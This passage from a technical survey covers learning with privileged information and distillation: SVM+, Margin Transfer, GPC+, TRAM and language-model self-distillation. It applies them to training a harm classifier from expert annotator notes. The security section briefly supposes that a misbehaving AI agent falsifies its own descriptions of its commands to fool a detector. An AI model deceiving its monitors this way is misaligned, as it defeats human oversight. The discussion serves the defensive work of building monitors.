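The label may also be wrong. If an annotator clicked "acceptable" on the housemate message, a classifier of the text and a classifier of the notes will both contradict the label, and the example will have a negative margin in both. A mislabelled example is therefore usually hard in both kinds of data. But if the person who mislabelled it also wrote the note, the note will probably support the wrong label. The example then looks easy from x* and hard from x, like the chemistry question, and Margin Transfer trains the text classifier towards a large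 margin on the wrong side.

Discounting an example is reasonable when its label is wrong and nobody can correct it. Lapin and colleagues illustrate this with two well-separated clusters of points and two stray training examples far from the boundary. The strays reduce an ordinary SVM to nearly chance performance, and giving them zero weight restores a nearly optimal boundary.

SVM+ cannot always make this correction. Lapin and colleagues place three examples at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, with labels +1, −1 and +1. A weighted SVM with weights 4, 6 and 2 draws a boundary at 1.5 and misclassifies the third example. The slacks are 0, 0 and 4, so the weighted average slack is 8/12, or about 0.67, while the plain average is 1.33. This violates the inequality above, so SVM+ cannot find that boundary with any choice of privileged features. The restriction matters less when the training set contains many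 examples well clear of the margin, because their weights can change without moving the boundary.

### Experiments on images

The main evidence on margin and rank transfer comes from photographs of ten kinds of animal. Sharmanska and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of the 45 pairs, using 100 training images and 200 test images per animal, and repeated the experiment on 20 random splits. The deployment input was a histogram of 2,000 local visual patterns. The privileged information was 85 attributes, such as "has stripes" or "lives in water". Rank Transfer had a higher average precision (a measure of ranking quality) than a ranking SVM on 34 of the 45 pairs, and SVM+ beat an ordinary SVM on 39.

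*Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* repeated the experiment with Margin Transfer and measured accuracy. Margin Transfer did at least as well as the ordinary SVM on 32 of the 45 pairs, and SVM+ outperformed it on 27. On average, the ordinary SVM was right 82.5% of the time, Margin Transfer 82.9%, and an SVM given the attributes 88.0%. Margin Transfer closed about 6% of the gap between the two SVMs. The change ranged from a gain of 1.9 percentage points for hippopotamus against rat to a loss of 1.3 for giant panda against Persian cat. The 2013 paper had concluded that x* never makes the classifier worse, but the 2014 paper treats such negative transfer as an unsolved problem.

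These conditions also favoured the assumption. The attributes were predicted from the photographs by other classifiers, not annotated by humans, so a photograph in which leaves hide half the animal was likely to be hard in both kinds of data. In safety work, the closest equivalent is a reasoning trace that a model wrote after reading x. An expert's knowledge of who sent the message is much less similar.

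Other kinds of privileged information gave mixed results:

- Bounding boxes, which mark where the object is in the picture. On 17 kinds of snake, SVM+ improved accuracy for 14 and Margin Transfer for 12. The largest gain was on rugby balls, where SVM+ raised accuracy from 76.1% to 82.9%, although an SVM that saw only the contents of the box managed 71.1%. SVM+ can therefore profit from x* that is worse than x for classification, which fits its looser requirement.
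- Product descriptions from shopping sites. An SVM on the text was right at least 96% of the time and an SVM on the image between 82% and 93%, but Margin Transfer gained almost nothing, and SVM+ lost up to 1.9 points.
- Rationales, in which annotators outlined the part of a photograph that had decided their judgement of whether a person was attractive. Rank Transfer did worse on women and better on men. With test sets of 8 and 4 photographs, neither result means much.

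*Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* attributes the failure with product descriptions to the text being "too easy". The margins separated ties from shoes but barely distinguished one tie from another. The paper's limiting case is to use the label itself as x*, which would give perfect accuracy but no information about difficulty. An expert note that restates the verdict ("harmful, clearly dangerous") is close to that case.

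GPC+ did benefit from product descriptions on a similar shopping task. Hernández-Lobato and colleagues trained on 200 images per task and repeated each experiment 100 times. GPC+ reduced the average error from 10.65% to 10.36%, while SVM+ matched the ordinary SVM. On the animal pairs, with features from a deep neural network as x*, GPC+ reduced the error from 17.60% to 17.47%. With the 85 attributes as x*, its difference from an ordinary Gaussian process classifier was not statistically significant.

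The 2014 paper also tested human judgements of difficulty directly. Paid online workers ranked sets of photographs of one animal from the most obvious to the hardest. They put clear, centred animals first and animals that were small, partly hidden or pictured with people last. The experimenters combined these rankings into a score from 1 to 16 for each image, rescaled it to between 0 and 2, and used it as ρ in the second step of Margin Transfer. The test covered all 28 pairs of eight animals. Accuracy rose on 18 pairs and fell on 10, for an average gain of 0.1 points. Margin Transfer with attributes gained an average of 0.2 points on the same pairs.

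The results for individual pairs give the assumption some support. Human rankings improved accuracy on all seven pairs that included the giant panda, while attributes lowered it on four of them. For pandas, the human ranking was also closer than the attribute ranking to an image classifier's ranking. For chimpanzees, the attribute ranking was closer, and attributes also gave the better results. This link between agreement and accuracy was noticed after the fact, from colour-coded charts, and some pairs do not follow it.

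### Testing the assumption before training

A trainer can make the same comparison in advance. It takes two cheap classifiers and a set of held-out examples:

1. Correct whatever labels can be corrected, because a wrong label lowers both margins and makes the agreement look better than it is.
2. Fit one classifier on x and another on x*, using the same part of the training set.
3. Compute both margins, yf(x) and yf*(x*), on the part left out. A large model can memorise its training examples, and they would then all look easy.
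4. Measure how far the two orderings agree, separately for harmful and acceptable examples.
5. Read the examples on which they disagree most.

A suitable measure for the fourth step is Kendall's τ, which *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* used. Take every pair of examples and count it as concordant if both margins put the two in the same order, and as discordant otherwise. Then

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant} - \text{discordant}}{\text{number of pairs}},$$

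which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The separation by label matters. The 2014 paper correlated raw scores over both classes at once, so part of its τ reflects only that both classifiers can tell a panda from a seal. With two equally large classes, two perfect classifiers whose orders within each class are unrelated would have a τ of about 0.5 by that method.

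Here is an illustration with invented numbers for six held-out messages, all harmful.

| Message | Margin from the text | Margin from the note |
|---|---|---|
| A. Threat against a named person | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| B. Request for ransomware, note "unsure" | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| C. Plan to poison a housemate | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| D. Request to track a former partner's phone | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| E. Novelist's poisoning scene | 0.2 | 0.3 |
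| F. Chemistry question, note "means to harm" | −1.0 | 2.0 |

Of the 15 pairs, 7 are concordant and 8 discordant, so τ is −0.07, too low for margin transfer to look workable. But B and F account for 7 of the 8 discordant pairs. Without them, 5 of the remaining 6 pairs are concordant and τ is 0.67. B needs a note from someone who knows about malware. For F, the trainer should keep the existing note and either ask for no more than the ordinary margin or replace the label with the proportion of harmful cases among messages with that wording.

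Six examples are far too few in practice, because chance alone gives τ a standard deviation of about 0.35 between unrelated orderings of six examples, compared with about 0.03 for 500. The image work also doesn't establish a value of τ above which transfer improves the classifier. A low τ is hard to interpret if the classifier on x has had little training data, because some examples with small margins would become easy with more data. Repeating the test with larger and larger training sets helps to distinguish these from examples that lack a necessary fact, which stay hard.

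Bokov and colleagues propose another check that needs only training data. They compare how well candidate models fit the training labels with and without access to x*, averaging over all the candidates before fitting any one of them. In their experiments, which included Gaussian process classification with privileged noise, this measure tracked the actual gain on test data as they varied the quality of x*. But it measures the potential of x*, and they state that a deployed classifier may not realise it. The note on the chemistry question would score very well on their measure because it almost gives away the label, but the rank-correlation test would flag it as a disagreement.

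### Whether a learner can ignore unhelpful notes

Bad privileged information should do no harm if training can learn to disregard it, which depends on the method.

In SVM+, disregarding x* means setting w* to zero, which gives every example the same slack b*, whereas an ordinary SVM gives each example its own. If the training set contains even one pair of identical messages with opposite labels, b* has to be at least 1 to satisfy both constraints. With b* = 1, a classifier that gives every message a score of zero satisfies all the constraints and minimizes the objective, so SVM+ learns nothing. SVM+ reduces to an ordinary SVM when the correcting function is flexible enough to give each example its own slack and there is almost no penalty on w*. Setting Δ to 0 in the SVMΔ+ variant also gives an ordinary SVM.

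Margin Transfer can fall back to ordinary training more easily. If the trainer restricts f* enough, all its margins drop below ε, every example gets the same ρ, and the second step is an ordinary SVM on a smaller scale. In GPC+, g can be constant, which turns the method into an ordinary Gaussian process classifier. The losses from GPC+ on the animal pairs were correspondingly small. With neural-network features as x*, its largest loss was 0.33 points and its largest gain was 0.66.

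Trainers also depend on validation data to decide when to use the fallback. In the 2014 experiments, accuracy fell on 13 of the 45 pairs even though the settings of Margin Transfer were chosen by cross-validation (repeatedly holding out part of the training set). This is unsurprising, because with 200 images the standard error of an accuracy near 82.5% is about 2.7 points, several times the average gain. Comparing two classifiers on the same images is more precise, but differences of a few tenths of a point are still hard to detect.

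Vacek had the same difficulty with handwritten digits, using people's confidence in each digit as the privileged ordering. With 80 training digits and a validation set of the same size, his method had an error rate of 9.4%, against 9.3% for an ordinary SVM. Averaging the validation results of neighbouring settings before choosing one reduced this to 8.9%. With a much larger validation set, his method reached 8.2%, against 8.9% for the SVM. The candidates had included a better classifier, but 80 validation digits were too few to identify it.

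So the defence works when the ordinary method is one of the options and the trainer has plenty of labelled validation data that resembles deployment. A trainer with that much spare data may not need the notes, since the data could go into training instead. A single setting chosen by validation also keeps or discards all the notes together, even if those on fraud help and those on malware don't. The trainer can avoid this by choosing a setting for each subject, or by going back to a margin of 1 on examples where the two classifiers disagree.

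## Theory and tests: what a student can learn from a teacher that sees more

Margin Transfer, SVM+ and GPC+ use expert notes to decide how strongly training should try to fit each example. Distillation uses the notes to change the training target from the label "harmful" to a teacher's probability, such as 0.9.

*Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard method, generalized distillation. For two classes, with the labels recoded as y = 1 for harmful and y = 0 for acceptable, it has three steps.

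1. Train a teacher on the pairs (xᵢ*, yᵢ). It gives each training example a score zᵢ, which is positive if the note suggests harm.
2. Turn each score into a soft label, sᵢ = σ(zᵢ/T), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and T is a positive number called the temperature.
3. Train the student f on the deployment input x by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(y_i,\sigma(f(x_i))\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(s_i,\sigma(f(x_i))\big)\Big].$$

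The loss ℓ is cross-entropy, which for a target s and a predicted probability p equals −s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p). The imitation weight λ runs from 0, where the student learns only from the labels, to 1, where it learns only from the teacher.

At T = 1 the soft label is the teacher's own probability. A higher temperature pulls it towards 0.5, so that 0.9 becomes 0.75 at T = 2. With many classes, this softening makes it easier for the student to learn which wrong classes the teacher ranks close to the right one, but a two-class problem has only one wrong class, so there is no ranking to learn.

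Distillation without privileged information relies on a large teacher with plenty of data, but a teacher that has good notes as privileged information can be a simple model that learns from few examples.

### The student learns an average

Many different notes can accompany the same message, and the student cannot tell these cases apart. Write t for the teacher's probability on an example and s(x) for the student's. Under squared error, the student's expected loss on a message x is

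$$E\big[(t-s(x))^2 \mid x\big] = \mathrm{Var}(t \mid x) + \big(E[t \mid x]-s(x)\big)^2.$$

The variance comes from information the student cannot see, so no choice of s(x) reduces it. The other term is zero when s(x) = E[t | x], so the student's best prediction is the teacher's output averaged over the information hidden from the student. Minimizing cross-entropy gives the same prediction because cross-entropy is linear in the target.

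Suppose the teacher reads both x and x* and its probabilities are correct. Then the average of its probabilities over messages worded like x is the true share of those messages that are harmful. Training on the labels alone estimates the same share. With unlimited examples, both methods produce the same classifier, whatever λ is, and the teacher does not raise the best accuracy that x allows.

The teacher in generalized distillation reads only x*, so it predicts an average over messages with the same x*, which can be wrong for a particular message. For example, the annotator of the ransomware request wrote "not my field, unsure". If half of all messages with such notes are harmful, the teacher gives the request a probability of 0.5, although its text is clearly harmful. Pure imitation trains the student towards 0.5, and λ = 0.5, which weights the teacher's output and the true label equally,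 trains it towards 0.75. A teacher that also reads x can avoid this error, but it needs a larger model and more examples, and loses some of the simplicity that made it useful.

Temperature can also distort the average. Say the teacher assigns 0.99 to the two poisoners among the 100 identical chemistry questions and 0.01 to the 98 students, for an average of 0.03. At T = 2, the soft labels become 0.91 and 0.09, and the average rises to 0.11. An operator can move the blocking threshold to compensate, but the distortion varies from message to message.

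### What the soft labels save

Even if the teacher does not change what the student eventually learns, it can help the student learn it faster by making the targets less noisy. Suppose two equally common types of people ask the chemistry question in the same words. Requests from one type are harmful with probability 0.9, and requests from the other with probability 0.1. The note shows which type is asking.

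The correct score for the question is 0.5. A raw label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 0.25. A teacher's target is 0.9 or 0.1, always 0.4 from the average, so its variance is 0.16. The student in effect averages its targets. With 100 examples, the standard error of that average is √(0.25/100) = 0.05 for raw labels and √(0.16/100) = 0.04 for the teacher's targets. With the teacher's targets, the student needs only 64 examples to reach the standard error that 100 raw labels give.

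The general rule is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = \mathrm{Var}(t \mid x) + E\big[t(1-t) \mid x\big].$$

The last term is the randomness left in the label once the note is known, here 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The teacher can remove only this randomness. If the note determines the label, t always equals y, so the variance is 0.25 again and there is no gain.

At the opposite extreme, a note that adds nothing to x gives a constant target of 0.5, with no variance. But 0.5 is also the number the student has to learn, and the note did not help the teacher learn it. More predictive notes make the teacher easier to train but its targets noisier for the student, so moderately predictive notes can be the best. Experiments on ranking search results have shown the same pattern.

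The benefit also depends on where the teacher got 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose it estimated them from the same 100 labels, as the share of harmful cases within each type. The average of its targets over the 100 examples then equals the overall share of harmful labels, which is the same estimate the student would get without a teacher, so the standard error is again 0.05.

The teacher has to bring in evidence from elsewhere, such as other wordings of the same question. If the training set holds 50 wordings with 100 copies each, and the danger of each type doesn't depend on the wording, the teacher can estimate its two numbers from 2,500 examples apiece. Those estimates are accurate to about 0.006, and the student's standard error for each wording is close to 0.04. This works because the rule that links notes to harm is simple and holds across many messages.

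Lopez-Paz and colleagues give a general argument of this kind. Let |F_s| and |F_t| measure the capacity of the student's and the teacher's sets of candidate rules. A student that learns alone has an excess error of order

$$\frac{|F_s|}{\sqrt{n}} + \varepsilon_s,$$

and one that learns through the teacher has an excess error of order

$$\frac{|F_s|+|F_t|}{n^{\alpha}} + \varepsilon_l + \varepsilon_t.$$

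ε_s is the error of the student's best rule, ε_t is the error of the teacher's best rule, and ε_l is the error of the student's best copy of the teacher. More data does not reduce these errors. Facts missing from x make ε_l larger, because the student cannot copy a teacher that uses them to tell identical messages apart. The exponent α lies between ½ and 1.

The teacher helps if its own capacity is small and α exceeds ½. The argument assumes a larger α, rather than proving it, on the grounds that a probability carries more information than a yes or a no. This assumption fails in the chemistry example, where the standard errors are 0.5/√n and 0.4/√n, so the exponent stays at ½ and the saving stays at 36% for any n. A faster rate is more plausible when x determines x*, because the targets for a given message then do not vary.

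### Four simulations

The same paper tests the method on artificial data with 50 features, 200 training examples and 10,000 test examples, and repeats the experiment 100 times. The students imitate only the teacher (λ = 1), at a temperature of 1. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Content of x* | Classifier that keeps x* in use | Student trained on labels | Student trained on soft labels |
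|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the true boundary; the labels are noisy | 96 | 88 | 95 |
| A noise-free version of x | 90 | 68 | 70 |
| The 3 features that matter, the same 3 for every example | 98 | 89 | 97 |
| The 3 features that matter, a different 3 for each example | 96 | 55 | 56 |

Distillation closed most of the gap in the two cases where x determines x*. For a safety classifier, the first row is like having an expert grade how harmful each message is instead of only saying yes or no, and the third is like having an expert point out the few signs that matter in every case.

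In the second row the noise in x is independent of everything in x*, so the student cannot learn to undo it. The true score and the best score computable from x have a correlation of 1/√2, so they have the same sign 75% of the time. No classifier of x can therefore exceed 75% accuracy, however good its teacher is.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues attribute the result in the last row to the student being a linear model, when the problem is not linear in x. Missing information is probably the larger obstacle. The three features are chosen at random, and x contains no information about which ones were chosen. By a rough calculation, this limits any classifier of x to about 60% accuracy.

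They also trained a student on handwritten digits at 7 × 7 pixels with a teacher that saw them at 28 × 28. The student gained from the teacher, but the gain shrank as the training set grew from 300 to 500 images. In a test on 50,000 colour photographs, the student saw noisy versions and the teacher saw clean ones, and only 300 photographs had labels. Distillation on those 300 alone did not help, but the student improved clearly when the teacher also supplied soft labels for the rest. An operator with many annotated but unjudged conversations could likewise use a teacher to supply soft labels for them.

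### Potential and realisation

Bokov and colleagues propose a training-data check that measures only the potential of x*. Their theory also covers the realisation of that potential, which is how much of the help a classifier keeps when it has to work without x*.

Their tool is a PAC-Bayes bound. It applies to a learner that spreads its trust over many candidate classifiers instead of choosing one. Before seeing data, the learner gives the candidates starting weights π. It then multiplies the weight of each candidate h by e^(−λr(h)), where r(h) is that candidate's average loss on the training set. In this analysis λ is not the imitation weight but a number that sets how severely a poor fit counts. The average factor is

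$$Z = E_{h\sim\pi}\big[e^{-\lambda r(h)}\big],$$

which is large when many candidates fit the labels well. Of all possible weightings, this one gives the lowest bound on the learner's expected error on new cases, and the bound falls as log Z rises.

Let Z* be the same quantity for candidates that read both x and x*, and let

$$\Delta Z = \log Z^* - \log Z.$$

ΔZ measures potential. If it is positive, the bound for a learner that keeps using x* is lower than the bound for one that never had x*.

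For realisation, a fixed rule T (no longer the temperature) converts each candidate that reads x* into one that does not. One natural rule replaces the candidate's output by its average over the notes that could accompany x, which is the averaging result again. Let D_T be the average increase in training loss when the rule removes x*. Bokov and colleagues prove that if

$$\Delta Z > \lambda D_T,$$

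then the converted classifier has a lower bound than one from ordinary training. The potential has to outweigh the cost of losing x*.

The proof is sound, but the condition can never hold because ordinary training already uses the weighting with the lowest bound among all weightings of candidates that take x as input. Converting the privileged learner produces another weighting of the same candidates, so its bound cannot be lower.

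Suppose two candidates have equal starting weights and λ = 10. Their training losses are 0.1 and 0.5 with x*, and 0.3 and 0.5 without it. Then ΔZ is 1.89 and λD_T is 1.96. Other losses change both numbers, but ΔZ never exceeds λD_T. These bounds therefore cannot certify that privileged information improved a deployed classifier, whatever the notes contain.

Privileged information may still have helped, since two classifiers with upper bounds of 30% and 35% on their errors may have true errors of 25% and 20%. A positive ΔZ therefore ranks the upper bounds but not the true errors. To show that one learner has a lower true error, its upper bound must fall below the other's lower bound. Bokov and colleagues also derive a test for this, which can show that a learner that keeps x* is truly better, but it faces the same obstacle as before when applied to the deployed classifier.

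ΔZ can still serve as a rough guide, and two toy experiments support this use. In the first, eight points come from two overlapping clouds, x* is the label of the cloud each point came from, and the learner has to estimate where new points will fall. When the experimenters varied the overlap and averaged over 14 datasets at each setting, ΔZ had a correlation of 0.911 with the improvement on test data. However, ΔZ cannot be positive in this experiment, because the candidates with x* have to account for the cloud labels as well as the points, and the probability of both together is never higher than the probability of the points alone. A trainer who required a positive ΔZ would therefore have rejected useful labels.

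The other experiment used GPC+ to classify 50 points as inside or outside a circle, with unreliable labels near the edge. The privileged information was a measurement of each point's distance from the edge. As the experimenters made this measurement noisier, ΔZ and the gain in accuracy shrank together towards zero.

Both tests varied a single property of one small problem, which is much easier than choosing between, say, expert verdicts and reasoning traces. Both used models that keep the same parameters when x* is removed, so neither involved a difficult conversion. Both also used losses without an upper limit, to which the bounds do not strictly apply.

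### Students that write text

In 2026 several groups trained language models using teachers that had privileged information. The students generate text, such as solutions to mathematics problems, travel plans, or commands to software tools, and none of them is a classifier.

The average is the best answer available to a classifier, but an agent that reproduces the average of its teacher's actions may have a bad plan. Suppose an agent needs a customer's file from one of two folders. A teacher that knows the location goes straight to the left folder half the time and to the right folder the other half. A student that imitates it learns to pick at random, when it should run a search first. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of such methods, calls this problem the imitation gap, a term from Weihs and colleagues.

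*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods in which one model is both teacher and student. The model has x* in its prompt only when it acts as the teacher.

In on-policy self-distillation the student attempts the task, and training maximises

$$E[\text{reward}] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher}).$$

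KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are, and β sets how much that distance counts. When the student comes first inside the brackets, the best compromise between several hidden notes is a geometric average of the teacher's probabilities, which stays low for anything that most of the notes make very unlikely. For the 100 chemistry questions with teacher probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it would give a score of 0.012 instead of the plain average of 0.03. Cross-entropy corresponds to putting the teacher first, which gives the plain average.

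In the other method, π-Distill, the teacher attempts the task. Training rewards the teacher for succeeding and for staying close to what the student would do. It also makes the student more likely to reproduce the teacher's successful attempts. A weight α sets the balance between training the teacher and training the student.

The experimenters wanted a smaller model to learn from a stronger one whose actions are visible but whose reasoning is hidden, as is usual with commercial models. They collected successful runs from DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter chat model and turned them into three kinds of x*: the tool commands with their arguments, the tool names alone, and a hint the smaller model wrote by summarising the run.

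The baselines used the same runs. Some trained the model to reproduce those runs and then applied reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever leads to success in the model's own attempts. One baseline also had access to the stronger model's reasoning. The table shows the percentage of held-out tasks that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Travel planning | Retail customer service |
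|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 3.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 27.5 | 23.9 |
| Copying actions, then reinforcement learning | 31.3 | 23.5 |
| Copying actions and reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3 | 29.1 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 37.5 | 27.3 |
| π-Distill, three values of α | 40.7 to 44.1 | 29.7 to 31.1 |

This is good evidence that x* can be more useful in the teacher's prompt than as text to copy, since every method except plain reinforcement learning drew on the same source. The advantage was less certain elsewhere. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the best π-Distill setting scored 25.3% on retail tasks and the baseline with reasoning scored 23.3%, but the baseline's score had a standard deviation of 3 points across runs. A Llama-based model failed every task at first and needed ordinary fine-tuning before either method could start.

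The kind of x* affected the two methods differently. π-Distill generally did worse the further x* moved the teacher's behaviour from the student's. When training updated only the student, bare tool names worked best on the retail tasks. On-policy self-distillation mostly did better with the fullest information, but the commands with arguments gave the worst result for the larger Qwen3 model on retail tasks. Penaloza and colleagues also found that x* sometimes made the teacher worse at first. In those cases, training only the student brought no improvement, but training the teacher as well taught it to use the information.

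### Answers, hints and irrelevant notes

The variance example implies that a note which determines the label does not help a classifier. Such a note can harm students that write text.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DOPD*, distilled an 8-billion-parameter model into one with 1.7 billion parameters and compared several kinds of privileged input. On C-Eval, a collection of exam questions in Chinese, the small model scored 60.4 before training and 63.0 after training without x*. Training with the final answer as x* lowered its score to 59.5. The score rose to 63.1 with fully worked steps, 65.8 with a short summary, and 71.3 with hints that named the steps but left out the working and the answer. On a second benchmark, LiveBench, the final answer also ranked last and the hints without working ranked first.

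Part of the teacher's apparent skill comes only from its extra information, which the student cannot copy. Yu and colleagues call this problem "privilege illusion". They address it by giving the student x* as well during training and checking where the two models still disagree. That disagreement cannot come from x*, so the student imitates the teacher most strongly on tokens where the disagreement is large and the teacher is more confident than the student.

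The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the notes' form. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, wrote the hints, and the method was designed around hints of this kind. Without any x*, the method did worse than plain distillation, which scored 65.2 on C-Eval. The paper reports no repeated runs for the comparison.

Reasoning models, which write out long deliberations before answering, have lost more accuracy. Robert and Qader report that when Kaur and colleagues gave privileged information to the teachers of five such models, average accuracy fell by up to 17%. That is a relative drop, so a model that had solved 60% of its problems would then solve about 50%. The same information helped models tuned to follow instructions.

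The proposed explanation is that a teacher with the answer in its prompt does not need to search for it, so it gives low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which a reasoning model uses when it turns back to try another approach. The student learns to avoid these words too, even though it does not have the answer and still needs to search.

A classifier that outputs one score doesn't search this way, so we can infer little about it from the 17%. A guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict is more like these students.

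Robert and Qader conclude that privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it from the information it will have when deployed. In the simulations, the student could reconstruct the exact distances and the fixed set of relevant features. This condition is harder to apply to text. The review classes a worked solution as impossible to reconstruct and a plan as possible, but a capable enough student could derive either from the problem. Whether x* counts as hidden therefore depends on the student as well as the information. The reviewers say that their ranking has only partial support, and that most of the evidence comes from recent preprints on mathematics with small models from one family.

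It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the content of x*. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, varied the material in the teacher's prompt and measured the change in accuracy on competition mathematics, averaged over five models. When the students' training attempts stopped at 256 tokens, the correct solution raised accuracy by 0.9 points, the solution to an unrelated problem lowered it by 0.7, and the correct answer alone lowered it by 3.7. With attempts of up to 1,024 tokens, the correct solution and the unrelated one each lowered accuracy by 1.0 point, and the answer alone lowered it by 5.0.

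They then replaced the correct answers with wrong ones. A 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 34.0% of the problems before training, 39.9% after training with correct answers, and 40.8% or 42.2% after training with wrong answers, depending on the kind. A 7-billion-parameter model fell from 63.5% to between 57% and 59% whether the answers were correct or wrong. The standard set-up used a single random seed, so differences of a point or two mean little. But if the correct answers had provided the useful information, training with wrong ones should have produced clearly worse results.

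Qwen3 models can answer in a long reasoning mode or a short one. When the student trained in the short mode and the teacher scored its attempts in the long mode, accuracy in the long mode rose from 53.5% to 56.2%. Another control removed the solution from the teacher's prompt, and accuracy still reached 55.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from the difference between the modes. Without this control, that gain could easily have been credited to the privileged information.

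Someone training a safety classifier can run a similar control by shuffling the expert notes among examples with the same label and repeating the distillation. Any improvement that remains did not come from the information in the notes about particular messages.

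## Experiments in other fields: malware, images, rankings and new domains

The closest precedent for a safety classifier trained on privileged information comes from computer security. Berkay Celik and colleagues divided the features of each of four detection systems into those available at deployment (x) and those available only during training (x*).

- Fast-flux bots. Some criminals keep changing the internet addresses behind a domain name to hide their servers. Of the detector's 19 features, 11 depend on registration records, location databases and lists of trusted domains, which can take minutes or hours to process. These 11 were x*.
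- Botnet traffic. The data held 1,553 samples of ordinary network traffic and 173 from Zeus, a network of hijacked computers. The x* was eight features, such as port numbers, that the malware's makers could easily change in the next version.
- Malware families. The task was to sort 1,746 malicious files into nine families from patterns in their raw bytes. The x* was a count of the commands in each program, which requires slow and error-prone disassembly.
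- Faces. The task was to recognise people in 1,348 photographs. The x* was cropped and aligned copies of the same photographs.

In the botnet case, x* is available at deployment, but an attacker controls it. Celik and colleagues suggested that withholding such features at deployment would make a detector harder to fool, but left testing this to later work. Safety trainers could do the same with an AI agent's own description of its command, which is informative in old logs but easy for a misbehaving agent to falsify.

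They compared SVM+, generalized distillation, and a form of knowledge transfer that predicts x* from x and adds the predictions to the detector's inputs. Their ordinary models were SVMs and random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three of the tasks.

| Model | Fast-flux bots | Botnet traffic | Malware families |
|---|---|---|---|
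| Random forest on x | 96.5 | 92.9 | 91.2 |
| SVM on x | 95.0 | 89.2 | 91.8 |
| Random forest with predicted x* | 98.6 | 93.3 | 90.1 |
| SVM with predicted x* | 96.7 | 92.6 | 83.5 |
| SVM+ | 97.3 | 94.0 | 94.6 |
| Distilled neural network | 97.5 | 95.7 | 92.6 |
| Best model that keeps x* in use | 99.4 | 98.7 | 96.6 |

SVM+ beat the ordinary SVM by 2.3 to 4.8 points. This is the fairest comparison here, although SVM+ had twice as many settings to tune. Predicting x* helped on the first two tasks but failed on malware families, where the byte patterns did not predict the commands well enough.

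The distilled network is harder to judge, because the comparison includes no neural network trained on x alone. The face experiment did include one, which was right 66.5% of the time, while a network that read x* was right 89.2% of the time. Distillation at a temperature of 1 added 6.6 points on average and 11.2 points at the best imitation weight, though the larger figure is the best of many settings.

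Accuracy also doesn't show which kinds of error changed. In the botnet data, a detector that calls everything harmless is right 90% of the time. For most of the models, the published accuracy, precision and recall are consistent only if harmless traffic counts as the positive class. On that reading, the random forest missed about 40 of the 173 botnet samples and raised false alarms on about 73 of the 1,553 harmless ones. The distilled network was more accurate overall but missed more botnet samples, with about 63 misses and 11 false alarms. SVM+ improved on the ordinary SVM in both respects, with about 84 misses instead of 94 and 19 false alarms instead of 84. Reporting recall on botnet samples at a fixed false positive rate would have made these models comparable.

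### Letting the network blame the annotator

In the security experiments, the training-only information x* described the case. It can also describe how the case was labelled, such as who the annotator was and how long they took. This matters because a neural network trained for long enough memorises wrong labels, and the features it learns in doing so are useless for new cases.

Collier, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer and Marginalize*, proposed a method called TRAM to prevent this. The network has a shared part φ, which turns x into features, and two output heads. The training head π reads the features and x*, while the deployment head ψ reads the features alone. Training minimises

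$$\ell\big(\pi(\varphi(x), x^*), y\big) + \ell\big(\psi(\varphi(x)), y\big),$$

but the second loss adjusts only ψ. The shared part learns entirely from the head that has x*, and the trainer discards that head at the end.

Suppose annotator 17 gets tired and starts clicking at random. The training head can fit those labels using the annotator's ID and the two seconds spent on each one, which leaves little error to push φ towards memorising the wording of the messages.

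Collier and colleagues tested TRAM on three datasets.

- CIFAR-10H holds 10,000 small photographs with labels from crowd workers, of which 79.4% were correct in the sample they used. The x* was the worker's identity, reaction time and number of earlier labels.
- For ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, they replaced human labels with the guesses of 16 neural networks and one "malicious annotator" that chose at random. The x* was the identity of the guesser and the probability it gave its guess. About 68% of the labels were correct.
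- Civil Comments holds comments from news sites with seven toxicity labels, and 405,130 of them were for training. The x* was 24 attributes recording which identities, such as "female" or "Christian", a comment mentions.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 20, 10 and 10 runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10H | ImageNet | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.0 | 71.7 | 97.8 |
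| TRAM | 70.1 | 72.5 | 98.2 |
| Distillation, teacher without x* | 70.1 | 72.6 | 97.8 |
| Distillation, teacher with x* | 70.2 | 72.7 | 97.8 |
| TRAM and distillation together | 71.8 | 73.8 | 98.2 |

On the photographs, plain TRAM did no better than distilling a network into a copy of itself without privileged information (x*). Adding x* to the teacher changed accuracy by 0.1 points. Combining TRAM with distillation did beat distillation without x*, by 1.7 and 1.2 points.

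Civil Comments is the dataset most like a safety classifier's task, and TRAM did better than distillation on it. However, a much simpler method also reached 98.2%. It trains one network on x and x*, then replaces x* with zeros at deployment. The x* was also of a different kind, describing the comment rather than the annotator.

### Which records helped

In *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023) kept TRAM fixed and changed x*. They used datasets with many wrong labels. For two of them, CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-10N, they picked a wrong label whenever an annotator had supplied one. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test images, averaged over five runs.

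| x* given to TRAM | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-100N | ImageNet-PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 55.0 | 80.6 | 60.4 | 47.7 |
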